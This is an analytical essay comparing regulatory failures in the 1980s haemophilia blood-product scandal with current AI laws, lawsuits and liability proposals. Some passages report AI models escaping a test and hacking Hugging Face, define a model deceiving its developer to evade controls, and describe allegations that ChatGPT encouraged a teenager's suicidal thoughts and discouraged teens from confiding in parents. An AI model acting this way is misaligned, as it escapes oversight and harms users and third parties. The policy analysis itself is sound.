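Furesz had a serious argument for flexibility. In November 1984 nobody knew when heated concentrate would arrive in quantity. If the bureau had banned the unheated product from 1 January, patients might have died of bleeding. If it had chosen a safe date, such as 1 July, the Red Cross might have waited until then even if the new product came early. The Red Cross had set itself a 1 July date, and it did wait for that date although the product came early.

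But the bureau didn't have to guess a date. It could have ordered the Red Cross to stop distributing unheated Factor VIII once its heated stock reached a certain size. At normal consumption of 840,000 units a week, the delivery records show when such an order would have taken effect:

| Heated stock required | Date reached in 1985 | Days before 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks' supply | 29 April | 63 |
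| 8 weeks' supply | 1 May | 61 |
| 13 weeks' supply | 5 June | 26 |

The last row is the three-month reserve that the Canadian Blood Committee had approved. Even that very cautious condition would have ended the use of unheated concentrate almost four weeks earlier. The first two dates are slightly too early, because the bureau did not clear Cutter's suspect batch until 13 May. If we count only Armour's deliveries until then, the Red Cross would have reached a four-week supply on 1 May and an eight-week supply on 13 May.

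Patients would probably not have run short if everyone had changed to heated Factor VIII on 1 May. The Red Cross had 7.8 million units of it that day and would have used about 4.2 million by the next delivery on 5 June, leaving 3.6 million, or about four weeks' supply. Hospitals and patients also held unheated concentrate, and they returned about 1.7 million units of it after the July withdrawal. Replacing that amount in May would have reduced the low point to a little over two weeks' supply. This is a thin margin, but the Red Cross had come within days of running out in the previous two years, and it would still have had about five weeks' supply of unheated concentrate for emergencies. The calculation already includes the effect of late deliveries from Cutter, which by 1 June had left the Red Cross 10.2 million units short of what it expected.

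When a condition depends on stock, an organisation can delay meeting it by ordering late. The Red Cross did not ask for bids until four weeks after the directive. The bureau could have set a date for placing orders without risking leaving anyone without treatment. The risk of shortage was a good reason not to name a final date in November, but it did not justify leaving out every other date or failing to ask for a stock count.

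### Withdrawing batches one at a time

The United States had faced a similar choice on 19 July 1983, when the FDA's advisory committee on blood products discussed what to do about a batch if one of its donors turned out to have AIDS. John Petricciani, who ran the FDA's Office of Biologics, told the meeting it was apparent that some donors to plasma pools "have been, or will be, AIDS victims". The committee advised against automatically requiring manufacturers to withdraw every such batch and preferred to judge each case separately.

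It was afraid of shortages. Michael Rodell warned at the same meeting that four frequent donors could contaminate the world's supply, and an automatic rule could have forced the withdrawal of that whole supply if those four were diagnosed. Usually the rule would have withdrawn much less, because most infected donors had no symptoms. Suppose that one donation in 10,000 carried HIV and that doctors had diagnosed AIDS in one in 100 of the infected donors. A pool of 20,000 donations would then have an 86 percent chance of containing the virus but only a 2 percent chance of containing a diagnosed donor's plasma. With these illustrative numbers, an automatic rule would have withdrawn few pools and protected few people.

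Still, it would have settled who had to act, which separate judgements did not. In late 1984 Connaught learned that it had made concentrate from plasma given by people with AIDS. One of the batches had not yet expired, and patients might have had vials of it at home. Connaught, the Red Cross and the Bureau of Biologics discussed the batch in January 1985, but nobody recalled it. Witnesses from each of the three later told Krever's inquiry that the other two had made the decision. Krever thought that if any one of them had been obliged to judge independently, it could only have chosen a recall.

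Some organisations never learned that a rule existed. In December 1982, the four American companies informally agreed to an FDA request to stop using plasma from high-risk places. Nobody told Connaught, the Red Cross or the Canadian regulator, and Connaught unknowingly became the only fractionator in North America still using plasma from those places.

The Institute of Medicine later recommended that the FDA always make clear whether its instructions to companies are mandatory or only advice. The Canadian directive also left this unclear, because it "recommended" what it was meant to require.

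### The British decision not to suspend imports

In May 1983 Spence Galbraith, who directed the public laboratory service's centre for monitoring infectious disease, asked the British health department to withdraw all products made from American blood donated after 1978 until the risk of AIDS was clearer. On 13 July a sub-committee of the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government on licences, considered withdrawing American concentrate and decided against it. The sub-committee said that Britain could not supply its patients without imports and that the perceived risk did not justify withdrawal. The Infected Blood Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the decision was wrong.

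The first reason was a sound objection to a complete ban, since Britain imported about half of its Factor VIII concentrate. But it was a poor objection to a partial ban, because children and people with mild haemophilia needed much less concentrate, and many could have used cryoprecipitate or the British product. Three weeks earlier, two leading haemophilia specialists, Arthur Bloom and Charles Rizza, had written to their colleagues that many doctors already reserved British material for such patients and that it would be "circumspect" to continue. Their letter left the decision to each doctor, whereas the regulators could have tried to make the practice a requirement.

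The second reason repeated the Canadian officials' mistake of counting AIDS cases, which Galbraith had avoided by allowing for the long incubation period.

Britain's failure differed from Canada's because Britain had decided not to make any rule on imports. Such a decision also needs a review date. Both of Britain's reasons for the decision could have stopped applying within months, as evidence of the danger grew and heated concentrate became available. The Institute of Medicine drew the same lesson from the American record and recommended that the FDA regularly review important decisions it had made under uncertainty.

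### California lets developers write their own rules

The same four questions apply to the rules lawmakers have now written for AI developers. A useful test is whether any of these laws would require a developer to install, by a certain date, a filter that stops its model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Such a filter works, and Anthropic's version now adds only about 1 percent to the computing a model needs.

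California's SB 53 is the main American law in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", their own account of how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

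The framework has to describe how the developer applies "mitigations", but the law does not name any. A developer that promises to run a biological filter on every public model breaks the law if it leaves the filter off, but probably doesn't if it promised only suitable protection. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, since precise commitments are easier to enforce. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

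Most of the law's firm deadlines are for reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. These are due every three months, but the developer, like the Red Cross, can set its own timetable instead, as long as it is "another reasonable schedule."

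The office reviews the incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a model or order a safeguard. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, so the Attorney General has a way to learn what a company has not disclosed. The public is less able to check on companies because the incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

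Anthropic's human feedback platforms went without a filter for eleven months, but SB 53's deployment duties probably did not apply because of how the law defines "deploy". A developer does not deploy a model when it gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it, and the contractors on those platforms were helping with training. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. That exception may well cover Anthropic's February 2026 report, which the company wrote before it discovered the missing filter.

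### A hack that the law missed

The law's first hard case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*) reported that SB 53 had not applied to the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered the narrower version a mistake.

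The definitions partly explain the gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company can be alarming and still meet none of these conditions.

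The state also acted through an investigation and a lawsuit. In September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI. A lawsuit followed in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the department accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people. If the case reaches judgment, a court may have to decide which safeguards were necessary. That decision could guide other developers, but it would come long after the tests in question.

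### New York removed a vague duty instead of defining it

New York's legislature originally passed a tougher law, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, and she signed them in March 2026.

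The complaint was fair, because the ban did not define an unreasonable risk or name anyone to judge it before a release. But the amendments removed the ban instead of adding a test and someone to apply it. They also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

The final text, published by the New York State Senate, is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any change in the three-monthly schedule for risk summaries. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they can operate in the state, and the office can fine them $1,000 a day if they don't. The office can also make rules to carry out the act, including new reporting requirements. The text doesn't clearly let the office order a particular safeguard, but the office could settle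 some of what the legislature left open. California's emergency office has much narrower powers to make rules.

As of December 2026, New York still has no rule in force. The original act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, but the amendments postponed it until 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026).

Illinois has also passed a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York copied much of California's text, which suggests that this influence has already begun.

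### Europe can order a specific safeguard

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its November 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the act did not change that date.

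The act does not list safeguards, but a voluntary code of practice gives examples of suitable measures, including filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. Developers that sign the code can choose among these measures, while those that don't must show that they comply with the act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused.

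The European rules described so far leave as much open as the American ones, but they give the Commission more power to intervene. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, and also lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

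The Commission could therefore give one organisation a specific instruction with a deadline, which the Bureau of Biologics did not do. It must gather evidence first, however, and may begin with a dialogue in which the developer offers its own commitments. Until the Commission acts, a developer without a biological filter has not missed any fixed deadline. The Commission will need both the staff and the will to use this power.

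### A voluntary framework with unpublished terms

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, so a developer can decline to take part without penalty under it. Early access would not by itself oblige a developer to fix whatever the government found.

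Officials have other powers, though, and that same month they used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. If so, its requirements are unusually ambiguous, because a developer can't be sure what it must do to avoid the government's displeasure. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration would not disclose information about the arrangement. Secrecy may be sensible for the details of a weapons test, but it may also leave a company outside the arrangement as ignorant of the expected standard as Connaught was in 1982, and the public can't tell whether anyone is meeting that standard.

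### Flexibility about the method

AI developers have a better argument for flexibility than the Red Cross had. If a law passed in early 2025 had required Anthropic's first classifiers by name, it would have tied developers to a method that was out of date within a year. Attackers also change their methods, so a safeguard that a legislature approves may be weak by the time a developer installs it.

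This argument applies to rules that name a tool, but a rule can require a result instead. The Bureau of Biologics could have published its six-log standard, required every manufacturer to prove it met the standard, and set a deadline, all without choosing between Cutter's heating process and Hyland's. A law on AI could similarly cap the share of dangerous requests that get past a model's defences in an independent test, and forbid release until the model passes. Regulators would have to revise the test often and keep parts of it secret, which is harder than measuring a virus. They would also have to stop developers from passing it by blocking all requests.

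None of the four measures does this:

| Measure | Does it require a known safeguard by a date? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework promises one | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only if the developer's own framework promises one | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Not in advance, but the Commission can demand one from a particular developer | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
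| US executive order of June 2026 | No | None |

The penalties matter because a developer saves money for as long as it leaves a safeguard off. If it spends *C* a year on running its models and the safeguard adds a share *h* to that cost, a year's delay saves *hC*. A fine *F* with probability *q* outweighs the saving only if *qF* is greater than *hC*. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models and has a turnover of $3 billion, a filter that adds 1 percent costs $10 million a year. That is ten times California's maximum fine for one violation, so even a certain fine would be cheaper than the filter. The European maximum would be $90 million, which outweighs the saving if the chance of paying it is above 11 percent.

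These round numbers leave out lawsuits and lost customers, which may worry a company more than any fine. They also count a year without the filter as a single violation. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, and if a court counted each day separately, the developer could owe $365 million for the same year.

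## Victims who are scattered, unaware or unable to prove their case

Lawsuits can cost a company far more than a regulator's fine, but somebody has to bring them. Bad publicity and lost customers can also force a change, and these too depend on people knowing that a product has hurt them. Diffuse victims are injured people who are scattered, unaware of the harm, or unable to show who caused it. That definition covers five separate conditions, any of which can weaken the pressure on a company:

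- The victims are scattered, so they don't know one another and nobody represents them.
- They are not yet ill, because the harm takes years to show.
- They are not informed of a danger that doctors, officials or the company know about.
- They depend on the product, so they are reluctant to criticise it or give it up.
- They cannot trace the cause, meaning that they can't prove which company injured them or that it acted carelessly.

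People with haemophilia were few, specialist centres treated many of them, and they had national societies, so they were not scattered. The British society had an office near the health department and met its civil servants regularly. If scattering were the main obstacle, these patients should have been among the best protected in medicine, but they met the other four conditions.

### Infected but not yet ill

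The American appeal judge Richard Posner (1995) wrote in *In the Matter of Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Incorporated* that the median time between HIV infection and AIDS in people with haemophilia might be as long as 11 years. On that figure, half of those infected in 1982 still did not have AIDS in 1993. Even if the risk of AIDS were the same every year after infection, only 6 percent would develop it in the first year, and the true share was lower because AIDS is rarest soon after infection. So there were very few sick patients to complain while companies and officials were deciding what to do.

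The delay also helped the companies in court. American states limit how long an injured person has to sue, and the time usually runs from when the person discovers the injury. In the mid-1980s, many patients learned they had HIV while they still felt well. By 1995 Posner expected few new suits, because the time limits were running out.

### Hepatitis as the price of treatment

Doctors found it easier to accept hepatitis because few patients seemed ill. The Institute of Medicine reported that in 1976, 6 to 26 percent of people with haemophilia had recognisable hepatitis and 2.5 to 7.8 percent had chronic hepatitis B infection.

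They also believed that most patients no longer needed protection. Adults who had been exposed to the virus usually had antibodies against it, and a vaccine, which became available in 1982, would protect infants and new patients. Heating concentrate therefore seemed to offer little benefit to the people who used the most of it.

This reasoning was sound for adults who were immune to hepatitis B, but not for children, who often developed chronic infections. It also didn't extend to other viruses. Once blood collectors were screening out hepatitis B, the non-A, non-B form caused 80 to 90 percent of the remaining hepatitis cases, and the hepatitis B vaccine did nothing against it. Immunity to hepatitis B couldn't protect anyone from undiscovered viruses either. A former trustee of the Haemophilia Society told the Infected Blood Inquiry that it had been naive to accept hepatitis as "the price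 to be paid" because a new blood-borne disease was bound to emerge. The witness spoke with hindsight, but there were warning signs at the time. Researchers had discovered the hepatitis B virus in 1965, recognised non-A, non-B hepatitis in the mid-1970s and found another hepatitis virus, delta, in 1977.

People held the same belief about HIV, and it led Robert Card to propose that Canadians with severe haemophilia should use up the unheated stock. But 16 percent of the regular concentrate users with haemophilia A in Christos Tsoukas's study had not been infected. Nobody could identify these patients until a test was available, so a policy based on the average patient put them at risk.

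### A patients' society that relied on its doctors

The Haemophilia Society could have challenged the specialists, but the Infected Blood Inquiry found that it mostly passed on what they told it. When David Watters became its coordinator in 1981, the only other paid staff were two part-time secretaries. The society received the main medical journals, but its staff rarely read them. It took its advice from a panel of senior specialists that hardly ever met. Watters thought the society was "more interested in maintaining a friendly relationship with those powerful clinicians" than in making good use of their knowledge.

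In January 1983 Watters sent a newspaper article about AIDS to Arthur Bloom, who chaired the national organisation of haemophilia specialists, and asked for guidance. Bloom replied that there was no need for undue concern and that Britain might expect two or three cases among people with haemophilia. In April he told the society's annual meeting that one of his patients might have a mild form of AIDS, but that cutting back treatment would be "absolutely wrong". Three days later he reported a patient to the national monitoring centre as a probable case of AIDS.

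On 1 May the *Mail on Sunday* reported that two British patients were suspected of having AIDS. Bloom wrote a reassuring letter, and the society's chair, Alan Tanner, sent it to every member without consulting the executive committee. The committee then agreed unanimously to encourage members to continue their treatment "until there was evidence to prove otherwise". In August the society asked the government not to suspend American imports without definite evidence that it was necessary. Officials who wanted to keep importing concentrate could then cite the support of the patients' own representatives.

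The society did not give its members all the information it had. A minister had told it that British patients were still receiving concentrate made from plasma that American companies had collected before they tightened their rules on donors in March 1983. The society left this out of its September fact sheet, which stated in capital letters that the advantages of treatment far outweighed any possible risk. By October the committee had serious doubts, but its advice hardly changed. As late as December 1984 it told everyone with haemophilia, however mild, to keep accepting what their doctors prescribed, even though it was already urging the government to import heated concentrate whatever the cost.

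Most committee members used concentrate too, so they were not sacrificing other patients to protect themselves. Ken Milne, who wrote in 1984 that patients had "no reason to be worried about using commercial concentrates", learned the following year that he had HIV. The members' dependence on the medicine better explains their behaviour. The trustees thought members would hate to lose home treatment or return to cryoprecipitate, and people who need a medicine have a strong motive to believe a doctor who says it is safe. Watters defended the society's silence partly by saying there was no real alternative to concentrate. The inquiry answered that patients should still have heard about the risk and decided for themselves.

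The extent of the industry's influence is harder to judge. Watters named drug companies among the society's sources of information, and the inquiry thought that one of Milne's papers read as if a manufacturer had heavily influenced it. Even Bloom found that paper too complacent about American imports. But the inquiry did not find that company money had shaped the society's advice. A patients' group could have been less trusting, as the Irish Haemophilia Society was. In May 1983 it told Watters it had the impression that the AIDS risk was "being played down", and it was pressing its own government to use Irish products.

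### Proving which company was to blame

In 1986 the Haemophilia Society took legal advice on compensation. Its lawyer thought most claims were unlikely to succeed, because it would be difficult to prove negligence and identify the right defendant. The society sent this confidential opinion to several leading haemophilia doctors, who were among the people its members were most likely to sue. The Infected Blood Inquiry called that indefensible. It was more sympathetic to the society's decision to tell the government that the legal claims were weak, because the society hoped to win quicker help by making a moral case.

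Patients often used several companies' concentrate, which made it hard to prove whose product had infected them. In a civil case, a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the injury. If a patient used equal amounts from four companies, and all four products were equally contaminated, the chance that any particular company caused the infection was 25 percent. The patient could therefore lose against each company, even if one of the four was certainly responsible. The CDC could link infections to the concentrate heated for 30 hours only because 18 of the 75 infected patients it studied had used nothing else.

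In *Smith v. Cutter Biological* (1991), Hawaii's supreme court allowed a patient who could not identify which company's product had caused the infection to sue the manufacturers, with each liable in proportion to its share of the market. California's supreme court had introduced this method in 1980 for victims of DES, a drug given to pregnant women that could cause cancer in their daughters years later. Market-share liability makes each company pay for roughly the harm it caused overall, although it may pay people harmed by another company's product. But many states refused to adopt it, and the patient in *Smith* still had to prove negligence.

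### Laws that protected blood suppliers

American law holds sellers of most defective products strictly liable, which means that victims can recover for their injuries without proving negligence. In 1954 New York's highest court ruled that a hospital giving a transfusion was providing a service, not selling blood, so strict liability did not apply. The Illinois supreme court took the opposite view in 1970, in the case of a patient who had caught hepatitis. Illinois legislators reversed the effect of that decision the following year, and nearly every state eventually passed a similar "blood shield" law. Many of these laws also covered products made from blood.

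There was a good case for protecting hospitals and volunteer blood banks. Patients needed blood to survive, no test could detect every case of hepatitis, and a charity facing unlimited claims might have stopped supplying it. The case was weaker for companies that bought plasma and sold concentrate at a profit, because they could have raised their prices to cover the claims.

Shield laws also reduced the incentive to invent something safer. Under strict liability, a company pays for every infection, so it saves money by finding a way to prevent them. Under negligence law, it pays only if it took less care than it should have, and it can defend itself by showing that nobody else had a better method. Some states judged blood banks by the customary standards of their own profession, so if the whole profession regarded hepatitis as an acceptable risk, a blood bank could lawfully do nothing about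 it. Posner noted that the companies' liability could depend heavily on whether a state applied the same standard to them. The shield laws therefore probably did more to delay the development of heat treatment than to delay its use after 1984, when a company that kept selling unheated concentrate could no longer say that nobody had anything safer.

### The ruling that broke up the class action

By 1995, about 400 people had brought some 300 suits against the American manufacturers. Those 400 people were around 4 percent of the Americans with haemophilia who had HIV, by the CDC's estimate. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that shame kept many others from suing. The companies had won twelve of the thirteen cases that had gone to trial.

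The plaintiffs in one of the suits, filed in 1993, sought to represent all the infected patients. Judge John Grady, who was handling the case in Chicago, decided that a single jury should settle whether the companies had been negligent. If it found negligence, each patient could rely on that finding in a separate case at home, where another jury would decide whether the negligence had caused the patient's infection and how much the company owed.

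The plaintiffs mainly argued that the companies had acted too slowly once they learned about AIDS. They also argued that the companies should already have been protecting patients from hepatitis B, and that the same precautions would, by luck, have stopped HIV. The lawyers called this second main argument "serendipity". It was similar to the Institute of Medicine's conclusion that heat treatment could have come before 1980.

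The companies asked a federal appeal court to stop the plan, and it did so by two votes to one. Posner, who wrote the decision, objected that a whole industry's future would depend on one trial. He guessed that if separate trials continued, the companies might lose about 25 cases and pay $125 million. But if 5,000 patients could rely on one verdict against the companies, they might face claims of $25 billion, and would probably settle to avoid bankruptcy even if they had done nothing wrong. He preferred to let many juries reach their own conclusions.

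Posner also objected that negligence law differs from state to state, so Grady would have had to give the jury a blended standard that no state used. The differences mattered especially for the serendipity argument, because some states make a company liable only for dangers it could have foreseen, and nobody in the 1970s could have foreseen HIV. Finally, he thought later juries would have to reconsider some of the questions the first jury had decided, which the Constitution forbids.

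Judge Ilana Rovner dissented, arguing that almost any large class action puts pressure on the defendant to settle, so that pressure could not justify stepping in before the trial. The companies had not raised the point in their written arguments. Losing would not have made them liable for $25 billion, because each patient would still have had to prove causation and show that they had sued in time. The companies could have waited for the verdict and settled afterwards. Rovner had doubts about the plan but thought Grady should have been allowed to try it.

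The objection about different state laws was serious, but the majority's use of the trial results was much weaker. Posner admitted that thirteen trials were a small sample, yet still inferred a "great likelihood" that the claims lacked legal merit. One plaintiff win in thirteen is compatible with a true success rate of up to 36 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the first cases to reach trial may not have been typical.

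Posner also thought patients could afford to sue separately because each stood to win millions. But a one-in-thirteen chance of $5 million is worth only about $385,000 on average. A lawyer working for a third of the award could expect about $128,000, before paying for experts and years of research into four companies' records. Many lawyers would decline such a case, even if better research would have improved its chances. Klerman, a legal scholar, notes that Posner praised class actions in many other rulings and considered them particularly important when many people had small, similar claims. Stempel, another legal scholar, lists the haemophilia decision among the courts' lost opportunities to use class actions.

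Posner's estimate of $125 million comes to about $13,000 for each of the 9,465 Americans whom the CDC believed to be infected, which shows how little the manufacturers might have had to fear from separate suits. His 1995 ruling can't explain what they did in 1984, however, and they settled with most of the remaining victims soon after it.

### Which AI harms have visible victims

The five conditions vary greatly between the people whom AI might harm:

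| Group | Scattered? | Harm hidden at first? | Uninformed? | Dependent? | Unable to trace the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemophilia patients in 1983 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Young people harmed by chatbots | Less so since lawyers and states took up their cases | Sometimes | Partly | Some | They can name the company, but causation is disputed |
| Victims of AI-assisted fraud | Yes | Usually briefly | Often unaware that AI was used | No | Usually |
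| Victims of a future catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some | Unknown |

Families who believe a chatbot harmed a relative are the best placed to sue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI. They had found months of his conversations with ChatGPT, and alleged that it had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The transcripts showed which company's product he had used and what it had told him. A patient who had injected four companies' concentrates had no comparable evidence of whose product had harmed him.

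It is harder to prove that a conversation caused a death. In its reply to the suit, OpenAI argued that Raine had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was over a million people a week, but the estimate doesn't measure how many ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in danger anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

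OpenAI has added several protections for young users since the Raines sued:

- In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link accounts, restrict features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.
- In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, so that it could apply stricter settings to anyone who seemed to be under 18. Adults whom it misjudged could prove their age.
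- In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

OpenAI released the parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. It had announced on the day of the suit that they were coming, so the suit may have sped up the work but probably did not start it. ChatGPT had by then been available for almost three years, and parental controls were already common in other products, so OpenAI could have offered them earlier. It is less certain that they were a known fix, because they work only if a parent sets them up and nobody had shown how much harm they would prevent.

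### The eight states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that dozens of private suits are also under way.

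The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion so that users would trust it. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona also alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. If that is true, the product itself can help keep victims uninformed and dependent.

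A state can sue without waiting for each victim to come forward. The states' suits against OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid misleading the public, and on public nuisance law, which covers dangers to a whole community. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) also reports that some want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Injuries to chatbot users have thus given these states a chance to seek limits on a danger that has not yet caused comparable injuries.

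OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lacked, and that no system could be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune noted that all the alleged incidents may have happened before the teenagers' version came out, which partly supports OpenAI's reply. But in October the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

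Suits like these can succeed. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, resolving claims by nearly every state. But both platforms had already been popular with teenagers for more than a decade.

### Fraud victims and the developer's records

Fraud victims often cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote the messages they received. Those who suspect AI seldom know which model the fraudster used, and the fraudster may have used several. The fraudster is also more obviously to blame, so a court might hold that the developer did not cause the loss.

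The developer may know much more than the victims. In August 2025 Anthropic reported finding a bot on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that offered Claude and other models to people running romance scams and helped them write emotionally persuasive messages. Anthropic could find this misuse in its own records, but the people who received the messages had no access to those records. They are like the patients who did not know which plasma had gone into a vial, except that they may not even know an AI developer was involved.

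Nobody can therefore judge the scale of AI-assisted fraud by counting lawsuits against developers. Regulators could learn more by requiring developers to report how often they detect such misuse and how they respond. But a developer that looks harder would find more cases, so a rule that punished high numbers would encourage it to look less.

### Whether liability can reach a catastrophe

People who might die in an AI catastrophe usually can't sue beforehand, because they have not yet been injured. Afterwards, nobody may be left to bring a suit, or no company may be able to pay. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent when the harm exceeds a company's assets, or when the company is likely to escape suit because the harm is dispersed, slow to appear or hard to attribute. A developer worth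 $500 billion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $5 trillion of damage, so liability gives it at most a tenth of the proper incentive to prevent such an event.

Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a larger danger, the developer should pay for that danger too. Suppose a careless practice has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a limited accident and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. No court could collect $1 trillion after the catastrophe, so courts would instead add $10 billion in punitive damages to the award for each limited accident. The developer would then expect to pay 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, which equals the expected cost of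 the catastrophe.

The idea is logical but hard to apply. A court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the limited accident had caused $10 million of damage, the punitive award would be 1,000 times as large. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the actual damage would be constitutional. The method also fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. Weil therefore also recommends strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, and compulsory insurance, which would make a developer pay something before any accident.

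Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as a model for AI liability. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless developers more. Strict liability would help victims who can't prove negligence, but losses above the limit would still fall on the public. Insurers would also have little past experience on which to base premiums.

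Existing law may already expose developers to more liability than they expect. The RAND report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2024) concluded that developers who neglect precautions face a significant legal risk, although nobody knows exactly how courts will apply the existing rules. That uncertainty could make a cautious company more careful, but a company racing to release a model may discount a judgment that could be years away.

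Public nuisance law lets a state act before anyone dies. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that California is using it against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The state calls the attack entirely foreseeable and wants the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger.

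Courts disagree about how far this kind of claim extends. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld one against former makers of lead paint, and the state did not have to prove whose paint was in which house. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against a maker of opioid painkillers. The California decision is encouraging for a state that cannot trace each injury to one company, but it concerned a poison already in people's homes. A court may be less willing to act against an AI model that might cause a disaster.

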